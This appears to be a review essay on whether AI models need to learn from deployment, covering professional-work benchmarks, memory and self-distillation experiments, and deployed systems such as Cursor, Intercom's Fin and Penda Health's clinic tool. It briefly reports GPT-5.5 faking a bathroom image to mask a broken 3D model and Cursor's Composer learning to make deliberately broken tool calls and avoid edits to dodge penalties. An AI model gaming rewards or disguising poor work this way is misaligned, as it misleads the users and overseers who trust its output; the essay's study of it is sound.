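With the complete briefs, the model also has less to work out for itself. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the briefs to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to figure out the missing context.

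With a brief of this kind, the tow adjuster might have to decide whether heavy weather caused the buckling on the dock's port side, using two attached surveys and the tug's log. Whoever wrote the brief has already decided that the dispute is about the port side, that the log matters and that nobody needs to commission a third survey. In the real job, she gets an email saying that the dock has arrived and the owner is unhappy, and she has to make those decisions herself.

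GDPval also leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, a company's private software or conversations with other people. Its graders judge the work without waiting to see how it turns out. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores on such tests wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs. They expect people to delegate more work to AI and spend more time planning and checking it, as many programmers already do.

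### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that people had already completed for pay, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The model receives the brief and the input files and gets one attempt. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but even two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

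Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Some reports, including Import AI (2026), give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the rest could be evaluated. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard also lists 15.8% and has no score for any newer model.

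The models also had more time and better tools in 2026. Brand and Burnham report that the original tests allowed one hour per project, with little relevant software installed. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. The Center for AI Safety also gave each model a second AI agent to critique its work as a demanding client would and send it back for revision. It's unclear how much of the rise these changes explain. But Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 in a similar setup, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it is more expensive to run.

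The critic replaces the feedback that people normally get from clients, and the Center for AI Safety found that it improved the results. But models are still poor judges of this kind of work. The Center's automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, though the 3D model was obviously malformed when opened. The gap in acceptance rates supports Greenblatt's point that models are worse than people at judging their own work. A model trained on its own verdicts would often be rewarded for bad work.

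The test excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. It also excludes work whose value takes time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. It therefore measures whether the client would accept the work on delivery and doesn't cover later outcomes, such as whether a building gets planning permission.

### Finding the facts among the files

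In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the model gets only the material it needs. Some newer tests come closer to specialised practice by mixing that material with irrelevant files, as happens in an ordinary office. Results on these newer tests vary enormously.

One of the narrowest tests is the tax set in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* series. It has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, on subjects such as partnerships, estates and international taxation. The agent has to search the client's records and notice problems that the client may have missed. To pass, it has to earn 95% of the points on a rubric. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%.

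With that threshold, a model could get most of each assignment right and still have a very low pass rate. If a rubric had 40 points, and a model had a seven-in-eight chance of earning each one independently of the others, it would earn at least the 38 needed to pass in 10.8% of attempts, the same as Sonnet 5.5's score. The 40 points are invented, and real mistakes tend to come in groups, so this is only an illustration. Whether getting most of an assignment right is good enough depends on which points the model misses, since a client might forgive an untidy schedule but not an undeclared foreign account.

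These are the best scores on several tests of this kind in autumn 2026:

| Test | Work | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, corporate law, consulting | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| HANDBOOK.md | Following a 100-page company handbook | 52.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| DAYJOB: Healthcare | Clinical, pharmacy, payer and compliance work | 48.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| DAYJOB: Finance | Banking, credit, investing, real assets | 42.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
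| MBABench 2.0 | Building financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% | GPT-6 Astra |
| GDPx | 11 specialised fields, including law and chip design | 12% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Tax assignments | 10.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

The APEX-Agents score comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* and the MBABench score from Snorkel AI. Surge AI runs HANDBOOK.md and the three DAYJOB tests.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced the test on which the best agent scored 12% in *GDPx*, at the beginning of November. In one of its 206 tasks, described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the model has to find the facts of a private equity deal in about 2,000 files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law and that only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6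 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so in those fields the test partly measured what the models were allowed to do. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of November.

Models score zero on GDPx's legal tasks but up to 75.5% on APEX-Agents, which is partly about corporate law. The APEX-Agents tasks are much shorter, taking an expert about two hours on average, while GDPx allows a model eight hours per task. About 90% of the APEX-Agents tasks ask for a text answer, which an AI judge compares with a rubric. Both results could be accurate for different parts of a lawyer's work.

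Scores on APEX-Agents have also changed quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%. Mercor has since released a new version of the test, so that score may not be directly comparable with newer ones.

GDPx omits insurance because its makers want to track the fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most money. An insurer would have to write its own test to find out how well a model handles tow claims.

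### Work that belongs to the judges

Tests can also supply realistic context by using tasks from a workplace and having the people who work there judge whether the results are good enough. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that the models could "not yet" automate the organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, on real tasks at Epoch. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

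Holding a model to the standard of an employee comes closer to testing autonomous competence than comparing two finished documents does. But an employee has usually had months to learn what the organisation likes. A model could fail because it writes poor research articles or because it doesn't know how Epoch writes them. Only the second reason would support even the narrower claim that a model has to learn one employer's version of the job from feedback.

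Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents research questions from unpublished work, so the models couldn't have read the answers. The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to give a success rate, and authors may be hard on someone else's answer to their own question. Still, the failure is informative because AI companies employ many AI researchers, so the standards of AI research should be the easiest for them to put into training tasks.

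Engineering is also the part of research that a program can check most easily. The agents failed on the overall result, which the authors had to judge. That fits Amodei's doubt about work that is hard to verify, though two papers are not enough to show whether he is right.

### Companies that sell both tests and training data

A model's high score in a profession has at least two possible explanations. The model may have applied general ability to a field it had never practised, or its developer may have paid people in that profession to write practice tasks. Either would show that a model can do well without learning from use. But only the first would suggest that it could also do well at tow claims, where probably no developer has paid for practice tasks.

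Outsiders usually can't tell which explanation is right. OpenAI says that Astra received targeted training for professional settings, but doesn't name the professions. The companies that write the tests often work in the training business too. Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI all do, and Scale AI helped create the Remote Labor Index. Tamindir reports that the 14 companies that wrote the GDPx tasks also sell training data to AI firms.

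Keeping the test questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private for this reason, while APEX-Agents had published all 480 of its tasks by February 2026. But secrecy doesn't stop a developer from buying very similar tasks, perhaps from the same supplier and written by the same accountants. The simulated computer shop that Mehta and colleagues used for training is also one of Surge AI's public tests. Claude Fable 5.1 now scores 77.4% there, compared with the 36.8% that GLM 4.6 reached after training in it. Fable 5.1 may just be a much better model, but if Anthropic had bought similar environments, the score would be weaker evidence of how the model handles an unfamiliar workplace.

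These companies also have a reason to make their tests hard, because low scores suggest a shortage of the data they sell. According to Brand and Burnham, the makers of APEX-Agents used AI to revise tasks so that models would find them more difficult, and it's unclear how much this made the tasks less like real work. Both incentives are reasons to be cautious about generalising from the scores to a whole profession, though neither makes the scores false.

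Past freelance work can be cheap to buy. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for a past project, so 10,000 similar projects would cost a developer about $410,000. A tow adjuster couldn't sell her settled claims because the files belong to the insurer. Buying examples could therefore quickly raise models' scores on freelance work while their scores on tow claims stayed the same.

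To separate the two explanations, a developer could publish a list of the professions in which it had bought tasks. The difference between scores in those professions and scores in others would be useful evidence about transfer.

### What a low score leaves open

Models often appear to fail for more basic reasons than a lack of experience, so figures such as 15.8% or 10.8% don't by themselves show that models need it. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations from the first round of the Remote Labor Index. They judged 45.6% of the results to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, and 17.6% had problems such as corrupt or empty files. Some results had more than one fault. One model delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, a mistake anyone could recognise without the client's feedback.

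Better instructions and tools can also raise a score without changing the model. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files before delivering them. The share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. On MBABench, Astra scored 15.8% when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and 7.9% in ChatGPT. Since the same model scored twice as high in different software, its lower score is poor evidence that it lacked experience.

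The freelancers whose work set the standard for the Remote Labor Index may also have had the advantage of several rounds of client comments, while the models had only one attempt. Such comments could help a model a great deal. But a model could use them within a single session, so any improvement would show that models need in-context learning, not that they need to remember anything afterwards.

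To show that models fail for lack of deployment feedback, a researcher would have to give that feedback to the same model and check whether the failures stopped. The cause of the failure would matter too. An insurer's model might accept a corrosion report without thickness readings because it was never given the firm's rule, or because it was given the rule in the claims manual and failed to apply it. The second problem seems common, since even the best model failed almost half of the HANDBOOK.md tasks, which test whether a model can follow a company's written policy. If a supervisor's correction were only added to the model's notes, the model might fail to apply that too. Feedback that changed the model's weights might teach it to follow the manual, but so might more practice with manuals before release.

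## Experiments that give the same model feedback after each task

In *Learning on the Job*, Valentin Tablan and two colleagues at The Memory Company had models attempt the same tasks with and without feedback. The weights stayed fixed, so the models could carry lessons from one attempt to the next only through an external memory.

### A simulated bank with 700 policy documents

The tasks come from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) and are set in a fictional bank. In each task, the model talks with a customer played by another language model. The model has to search 698 documents to find the bank's rules. The documents also name 51 software tools, which the model can use only after finding them there. A program then checks whether the bank's final records are exactly right.

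In one task, a customer wants to close her credit card because of the annual fee. The model has to check for open disputes and pending replacement cards, collect the $75 she owes, look for earlier attempts to keep her as a customer, and record her reason for leaving. It should then notice that she has had the card for three years, which entitles her to a year without the fee. It fails if it misses a step or takes the steps in the wrong order.

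Tablan and his colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No feedback.** The model can search the documents, but it starts every conversation afresh.
- **A verdict.** After each conversation, the model finds out whether it succeeded and writes a lesson in the external memory.
- **A correction.** After a failure, the model also receives the full list of actions that would have succeeded.

The model attempted all 97 tasks in each of four rounds, starting the first with an empty memory.

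| Model | Feedback | Average success | Passed in round 1 | Passed in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 6 of 97 | 7 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict | 10.3% | 5 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Correction | 17.0% | 9 of 97 | 23 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 22 of 97 | 24 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correction | 39.7% | 26 of 97 | 48 of 97 |

For Mistral Large, an open model, verdicts raised the average success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections to 2.6 times. Corrections also helped Claude Sonnet 5, which started out much better at the tasks. But after up to three corrections on each task, Sonnet 5 still failed 49 of the 97 tasks in the last round, so it was far from able to work unsupervised.

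Without feedback, Mistral Large failed 84 of the tasks in all four rounds. It solved 22 of these with corrections and 5 with verdicts. Luck probably accounts for some of the 22, because a task counts as solved if the model passes it once in four attempts. In the results for individual tasks, it passed 13 of the 22 exactly once. It passed three of them in the first round, before it had received any correction on them. The average success rates don't depend on this way of counting.

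### One task from failure to retry

The customer in task 008 wants the highest possible interest on her savings and will open other products if they help. Shi and colleagues explain that the bank's documents advertise a bonus rate for customers who combine a savings account with a certain credit card. Many models recommended the card, even though another savings account pays more than the bonus rate without any bonus of its own.

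Mistral Large failed this task in the first round of the correction condition. The next steps were the same for every failed task:

1. Software compared the model's actions with the correct ones and marked the differences.
2. The model went back over the conversation and wrote a rule. *Learning on the Job* gives the template for these rules but not the rules themselves. This one might have read: "WHEN a customer wants the highest savings rate and is willing to open other products, THEN open the account with the highest basic rate. Do not apply for the card."
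3. A program checked the rule for essential details, such as the name of the account, and sent it back if any were missing.
4. In the next round, the model had a new conversation with the same customer, who might word things differently. A reminder in its instructions told it to search the memory before acting.

Mistral Large passed task 008 in all three remaining rounds. When the feedback was only a verdict, the model didn't receive the right answer after a failure, so it could only write a warning against what it had done. It failed the first two rounds and passed the last two. Without feedback, it passed the first round but failed the next three because it had no way to keep the answer it had found.

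Corrections didn't always work. In task 053, a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise her credit limit, in that order. The bank automatically refuses to raise the limit of anyone with an open dispute, so the model has to notice the conflict and plan around it. Neither model ever passed, even though the correction listed the right actions after every failure.

### Remembering an answer or learning the job

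The same 97 tasks came up four times, and a correction on one attempt came close to giving the model the answer for the next. The experiment therefore mainly measures whether a model can remember how to do a task it has already seen.

In reply to this objection, Tablan and colleagues say that the simulated customer doesn't repeat the same words, so the model has to recognise the situation, and that one model can use another's notes. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 28.9% when it read Sonnet 5's notes, and Sonnet 5's rose to 31.4% when it read Mistral Large's. A firm that replaces its model could therefore keep the old one's notes, whereas it would have to repeat any training of the weights. But the model reading the notes was doing the same 97 tasks, so the result doesn't show that the lessons apply to new tasks.

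The first round is better evidence about new tasks. By the time the model reached the last of them, its memory contained lessons from most of the others. If those lessons had helped, the models with memory should have clearly outperformed the baseline. Mistral Large passed 5 tasks with verdicts and 9 with corrections, compared with 6 without feedback, and Sonnet 5 passed 26, compared with 22 without feedback. These differences are small enough to be chance. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own rule, so a lesson from one does little to help with another. An insurer that argued about the same kind of corrosion every month would gain more from such a memory than one whose claims rarely resemble each other.

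Even when a model had passed a task in one round, it sometimes failed it in the next. With verdicts, Mistral Large passed such tasks again 88% of the time, but this figure comes from only 26 cases. With corrections the rate was 65%, hardly better than the 61% it managed with no memory, when it tended to pass the same few easy tasks repeatedly. Corrections may look worse than verdicts here because they helped the model pass harder tasks. Sonnet 5 did better, with 83% compared with 70% for its baseline. Either way, an insurer would need to keep checking work that the model had recently got right.

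The feedback was also better than any real employer's, because the program that marked the tasks never made a mistake and never made the model wait. A supervisor at the tow insurer may miss an error, and an arbitrator's decision may take three years. It would be useful for someone else to repeat the experiment, since The Memory Company makes the memory system it used and each condition ran only once. Tablan and colleagues have released their data and software, which makes this possible.

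### Would the right documents have been enough?

A better manual might have helped the models as much as feedback did. Shi and colleagues tested something close to this by giving an earlier group of models exactly the documents that each task required. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 39.7% of its attempts, compared with at most 24.7% when it had to search for the documents. It passed all four attempts on only 26.8% of the tasks. When they put all 698 documents in the model's input, the best score was about 12%.

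Even with perfect search, those models would still have failed most tasks. Sonnet 5 passed 49% of the tasks in its last round with corrections. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 5 is a newer model, but corrections may well have added something that the documents didn't. A correction lists the actions to take, which the model would otherwise have to work out from the bank's policy.

But the models had access to all the information they needed before they received any feedback. Two reviewers checked that each task could be done using only the documents supplied for it and the bank's tools, so a model that reasoned well enough from written policies could pass every task at the first attempt. The banking experiment shows that feedback can make up for poor reasoning without any retraining. Better training before release might also fix that poor reasoning.

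### New questions in a familiar workplace

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests models on knowledge they can't get from training or from a manual. In one part, the model answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The model may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it runs fewer. Because each question is new, it helps to remember how the database works but not to remember earlier answers. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of the data changes format.

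The other parts involve software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and a strategy game. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic. To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran each system both with and without its earlier experience and calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

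Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average gain, 25.4%, with its entire history in its context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, a more elaborate system that updates a set of lessons after each problem, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Models often gave too much weight to the latest cases. They also kept using incorrect early assumptions about the database after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong.

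These results are less favourable to external memory than the banking study's, and they come from researchers mostly at universities and the data company Snorkel AI, rather than a company testing its own memory system. They don't show how much a better learner could gain, because for many of the tasks nobody knows the best way to learn. They also don't show that a whole profession requires deployment feedback. The test deliberately uses facts about one workplace, so it addresses the narrower claim that AI needs feedback to learn one employer's version of a job. Even for that, feedback may not be necessary, because whoever built the database could have written down most of its peculiarities in an afternoon.

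### Training a model to learn from earlier tasks

Models may use experience badly because their developers have mostly trained them on separate tasks. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) explored this with simple text games that share a hidden pattern. In one game, the model must find a number between 1 and 1,000, and after each guess it learns whether the number is higher or lower. It plays ten times in a row, and the number is always 592, 781 or 926. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still started the ninth game from the middle of the range.

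Sometimes a model identified a pattern but didn't use it. In a version with numbers from 365 to 10,365, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote before its tenth game that all the earlier answers had been between 1,461 and 2,278, but then guessed 5,365. The models in these tests are no longer among the strongest, but an insurer would worry about a similar mistake, in which a model might note that a surveyor had been wrong twice and then accept his third report.

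Mittal and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in two ways. The first method based each reward on a single game. The second based it on the total score over ten related games, which rewarded the model for using the early games to discover the pattern. Across six types of game, the second method produced scores that were on average 39% higher than the first method's and 99% higher than the untrained model's. In Wordle, the model's score fell by 61% between the first and last games of a series after training with the first method, but rose by 11% after training with the second.

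The model's weights didn't change while it played a series. Training had taught it to learn better from its context. Developers could do such training before release, which would make changing the weights afterwards less important. The model would still need each firm's corrections, but it would make better use of them.

It is unclear how far this skill carries over. When the game was familiar but the pattern was new, the second method still beat the first by 26%. When the whole game was new, the trained model scored 14% higher than the untrained one. Mittal and colleagues don't report a comparison with a model trained on single games for this test, so the 14% gain could come from getting better at word and number games in general. Tow claims also differ from these games much more than the games differ from one another.

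### Keeping the whole record, or notes on it

The database results suggest that a model should keep its full history in context, but that history would grow very large over years of work. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives a figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B. At that rate, a history of a little over 400,000 tokens would take up more space than the model itself, which is 140 gigabytes. If an insurer handled 300 tow claims a year at 20,000 tokens each, a year's record would need about 1.9 terabytes.

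Llama 3 is an old model, and Dwarkesh Patel thinks that compressing the record, or consulting only part of it at a time, may solve much of the storage problem. He also has an objection that more storage wouldn't resolve. He argues that people get better at a job by turning experience into a few sound intuitions, and that some people who remember every detail have trouble with abstractions. But this is only an analogy, and Sonnet 4.6 learned more from its full history than from its own notes.

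The text of those 300 claims would fit in about 25 megabytes, so an external memory needs very little storage. Deciding what to write and finding it again are harder. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which condensing a long session into a summary lost 60% of the facts and dropped some of the rules the model was supposed to follow, with no sign that they were missing. Another study they cite found that similar entries in a growing memory interfere with one another, and that revising a fact doesn't update every entry that depends on it. If the tow insurer lowered the amount above which payments need a second signature, someone might correct one note while three others still gave the old figure.

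### Putting the lesson into the weights

Fine-tuning a model on examples of a lesson can make the lesson permanent, but it tends to damage the model's existing knowledge. A newer method, on-policy self-distillation, uses the model's ability to learn within a session to train its weights.

Suppose the adjuster has spent a session explaining how her firm treats corrosion. The developer then uses two copies of the model. The informed copy has the session in its context, and the plain copy doesn't. The plain copy drafts an assessment of a damaged plate. The informed copy goes through this draft token by token and calculates how likely it would have been to write each one. Training then adjusts the plain copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the informed copy's. In its basic form, the method minimises the average of

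log [ *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ]

where *x* is the task, *c* is the session, *y* is the plain copy's draft, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that draft. If the plain copy gives the word "weather" a probability of 70% and the informed copy gives it 20%, that word contributes log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. If they agree, it contributes nothing.

This method is much like the DAgger algorithm because the model gets corrections on its own drafts, but they come from the informed copy instead of an expert. It needs no separate scorer, and it gives feedback on every word instead of a single reward for the whole draft. Patel points out that once the plain copy makes a mistake, the rest of its draft follows from it, and the informed copy's advice on the rest is less useful. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the extra context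 can be a worked example supplied beforehand or feedback on the attempt itself. A supervisor's comments on a draft could therefore serve as that context.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested the method with worked examples. They first used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that had happened after its training ended. Some test questions were directly about the articles, while others were indirect, such as which countries had needed international aid that year.

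| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right article in the model's input | 91% | 100% |
| Further training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

After self-distillation stored the facts in its weights, the model was almost as accurate as when given the right article. For facts already written down, then, changing the weights didn't make the model more accurate than supplying the document, but it removed the need to find the document each time.

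The researchers also trained one model on chemistry questions, software tools and medical questions, one after another. The model kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began.

They also took a model that normally reasons at length and trained it on medical questions that came with answers but no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its reasoning shorter, while self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7%. This result is relevant to an insurer's old files, which may record what the adjuster paid but not why.

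The evidence falls short of claims, mentioned in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), that such methods make continual learning "near seamless". Shenfeld and colleagues report that some loss of older abilities remains, and that their method needs about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning. They used expert examples, and they leave learning from noisy examples or users' conversations to future work. They also tested only three skills in a row, far fewer than a professional learns over a career. However, the method worked better as models got larger. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with 3 billion parameters, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. Larger models learn more within a session, so the informed copy is a better teacher.

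The method works only if the extra context improves the informed copy's behaviour. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this explicit in a simplified mathematical model, where one quantity measures how far the context alone moves the model towards the right behaviour. When that quantity is zero, the informed copy has no advantage to pass on. For example, if a model still accepts a corrosion report without thickness readings when it has the claims manual, the method would teach it nothing useful about that rule.

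In the same model, how much the new training affects an old task depends on a second quantity, the similarity between the two tasks' inputs. Tow claims look much like ordinary ship claims. If an insurer trained an AI model to treat buckled plates on retired rigs as suspicious, the model might also flag them too often on cargo ships. The insurer would therefore have to retest it on ordinary claims after each update.

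## Systems that already learn from their users

Several companies already train models on how people respond to them at work. Most published results come from the companies that sell the products, so they deserve some caution.

### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor is a program for writing code. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves her cursor, the program's Tab model predicts her next edit. If the model's confidence is high enough, Cursor shows her the edit, and she can press Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company behind Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept these suggestions.

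Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model does best by showing nothing when *p* is lower. Cursor's real formula also accounts for the size of the edit.

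The method needs users' responses to the current version of the model, because responses to an older version don't directly show how to improve the new one. Each time training changes the weights, Cursor has to release the new version and collect more responses. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, and the model handled over 400 million requests a day. This is close to live learning, although every user gets the same model.

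The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and they would accept 32% of those, or about 25 again. Rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but doesn't show that it got better at writing code.

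GitHub updates a similar feature in its Copilot tool more slowly. It trains dozens of candidate models a month and tries the most promising on a small share of real requests, tracking how often programmers accept the suggestions. This feedback helps GitHub choose among finished models. Neither company compares the two approaches in its account.

### A coding agent trained on live sessions

Cursor later applied its method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the process as of March 2026:

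1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse at anything.

A full cycle takes about five hours. When Cursor compared versions on real users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. The agent's response time also fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles these gains took.

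Simulated coding environments still provide most of Composer's training. Jackson and colleagues added training on real sessions because they found it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Live training therefore refined a model that could already do much of the work, and the published gains in quality are modest.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had called a software tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

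Similarly, a claims model might keep commissioning surveys instead of settling claims if its reward fell after a bad settlement but not after a request for another survey. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users who want something done will complain. But Composer gets responses from a very large number of users, usually within an hour, while a tow insurer might take a year to notice that its model had not settled any claims.

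Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would be new. The online learning that companies have shipped so far teaches a model the same thing across millions of users, as Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He thinks one user's sessions contain too little data to improve a capable model's weights by current methods.

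### Customer service

Fin, an AI agent made by the software company Intercom, answers customers' questions for other businesses. It originally relied on general models. Fortune (2024) reported that Fin resolved 51% of issues on average after Intercom switched from an OpenAI model to Claude.

In 2026, Intercom replaced the general model that wrote Fin's answers with Apex, a model it had trained on its own customer-service data. Fin was then resolving almost two million issues a week, according to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*. In Intercom's own benchmarks, shared with VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of issues without human help. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* also reports that Apex beat every leading general model when tested in real use over the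 previous six months.

An advantage of two percentage points is worth a lot of money to a company that handles millions of conversations. But general models came within two points of Apex, presumably without any training on Fin's conversations. Fin's other components helped them, though, and Intercom had already trained some of these on its own data, such as the model that searches a client's documents.

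Intercom also reports a much larger gain for one gaming company, whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. However, Apex had replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which was well behind the best general models by then, so switching to any newer model might have produced some of the gain.

The next version, Apex 2.0, achieved 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the original, according to Fin. Intercom had added training data and started from a stronger base model, so we can't tell how much the extra conversations helped. A related model for requests with several steps achieved 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5. This could mean that experience of real conversations helps more when the work is complicated and each client has its own rules. The 15% figure is Intercom's most encouraging for niche fields, but the company doesn't give the underlying rates, and nobody independent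 has checked it.

Apex learns through ordinary retraining, so a customer who corrects Fin today doesn't change how it answers her tomorrow.

### Clinics where the staff learned and the model didn't

An organisation can also learn from a deployment while the model stays the same. In early 2025, Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave about half its clinicians a tool called AI Consult. The tool read their notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red signal before continuing but could ignore its advice.

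*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared visits by clinicians who had the tool with visits by clinicians who did not, 39,849 in total. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its employees helped write it. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions that described Penda's clinics and summarised the relevant medical guidelines, but nobody trained the model on Penda's cases.

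Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Those with it made fewer errors, and in three of the four categories the difference grew after the first month:

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
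| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

During the first month, clinicians had some training but little encouragement to use the tool. Penda then coached them, showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues, and praised those who did well. But during the first month Penda had also rewritten the tool's instructions so that it stopped calling for tests the clinics couldn't do, and cut its average response time to under three seconds. The table doesn't show how much of the rise came from encouraging clinicians and how much from improving the tool. The uncertainty ranges for treatment errors also overlap, at −3.0% to 11.1% in the first month and 6.8% to 18.3% afterwards, so some of the rise may be due to chance.

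The clinicians without access provide better evidence. Penda ran the tool silently during their visits and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The share of their visits in which the first signal was red stayed at 45% to 50%. Among clinicians who could see the alerts, it fell from 45% to 35%. New instructions would have affected both groups, so the share probably fell because clinicians had begun to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Some may only have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Clinicians with access also acted on more of the alerts they received, and the share of their visits that ended with an alert unresolved fell from 35–40% to 20%.

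The gains therefore grew because of changes in the staff, the workflow and the tool's instructions, none of which involved the model's weights. The new instructions were a kind of learning from deployment, but Penda's team did the learning and wrote down the result. An insurer whose settlements improved in the year after it adopted AI would need to check whether similar changes were responsible, since its adjusters might simply have started attaching thickness readings to every file.

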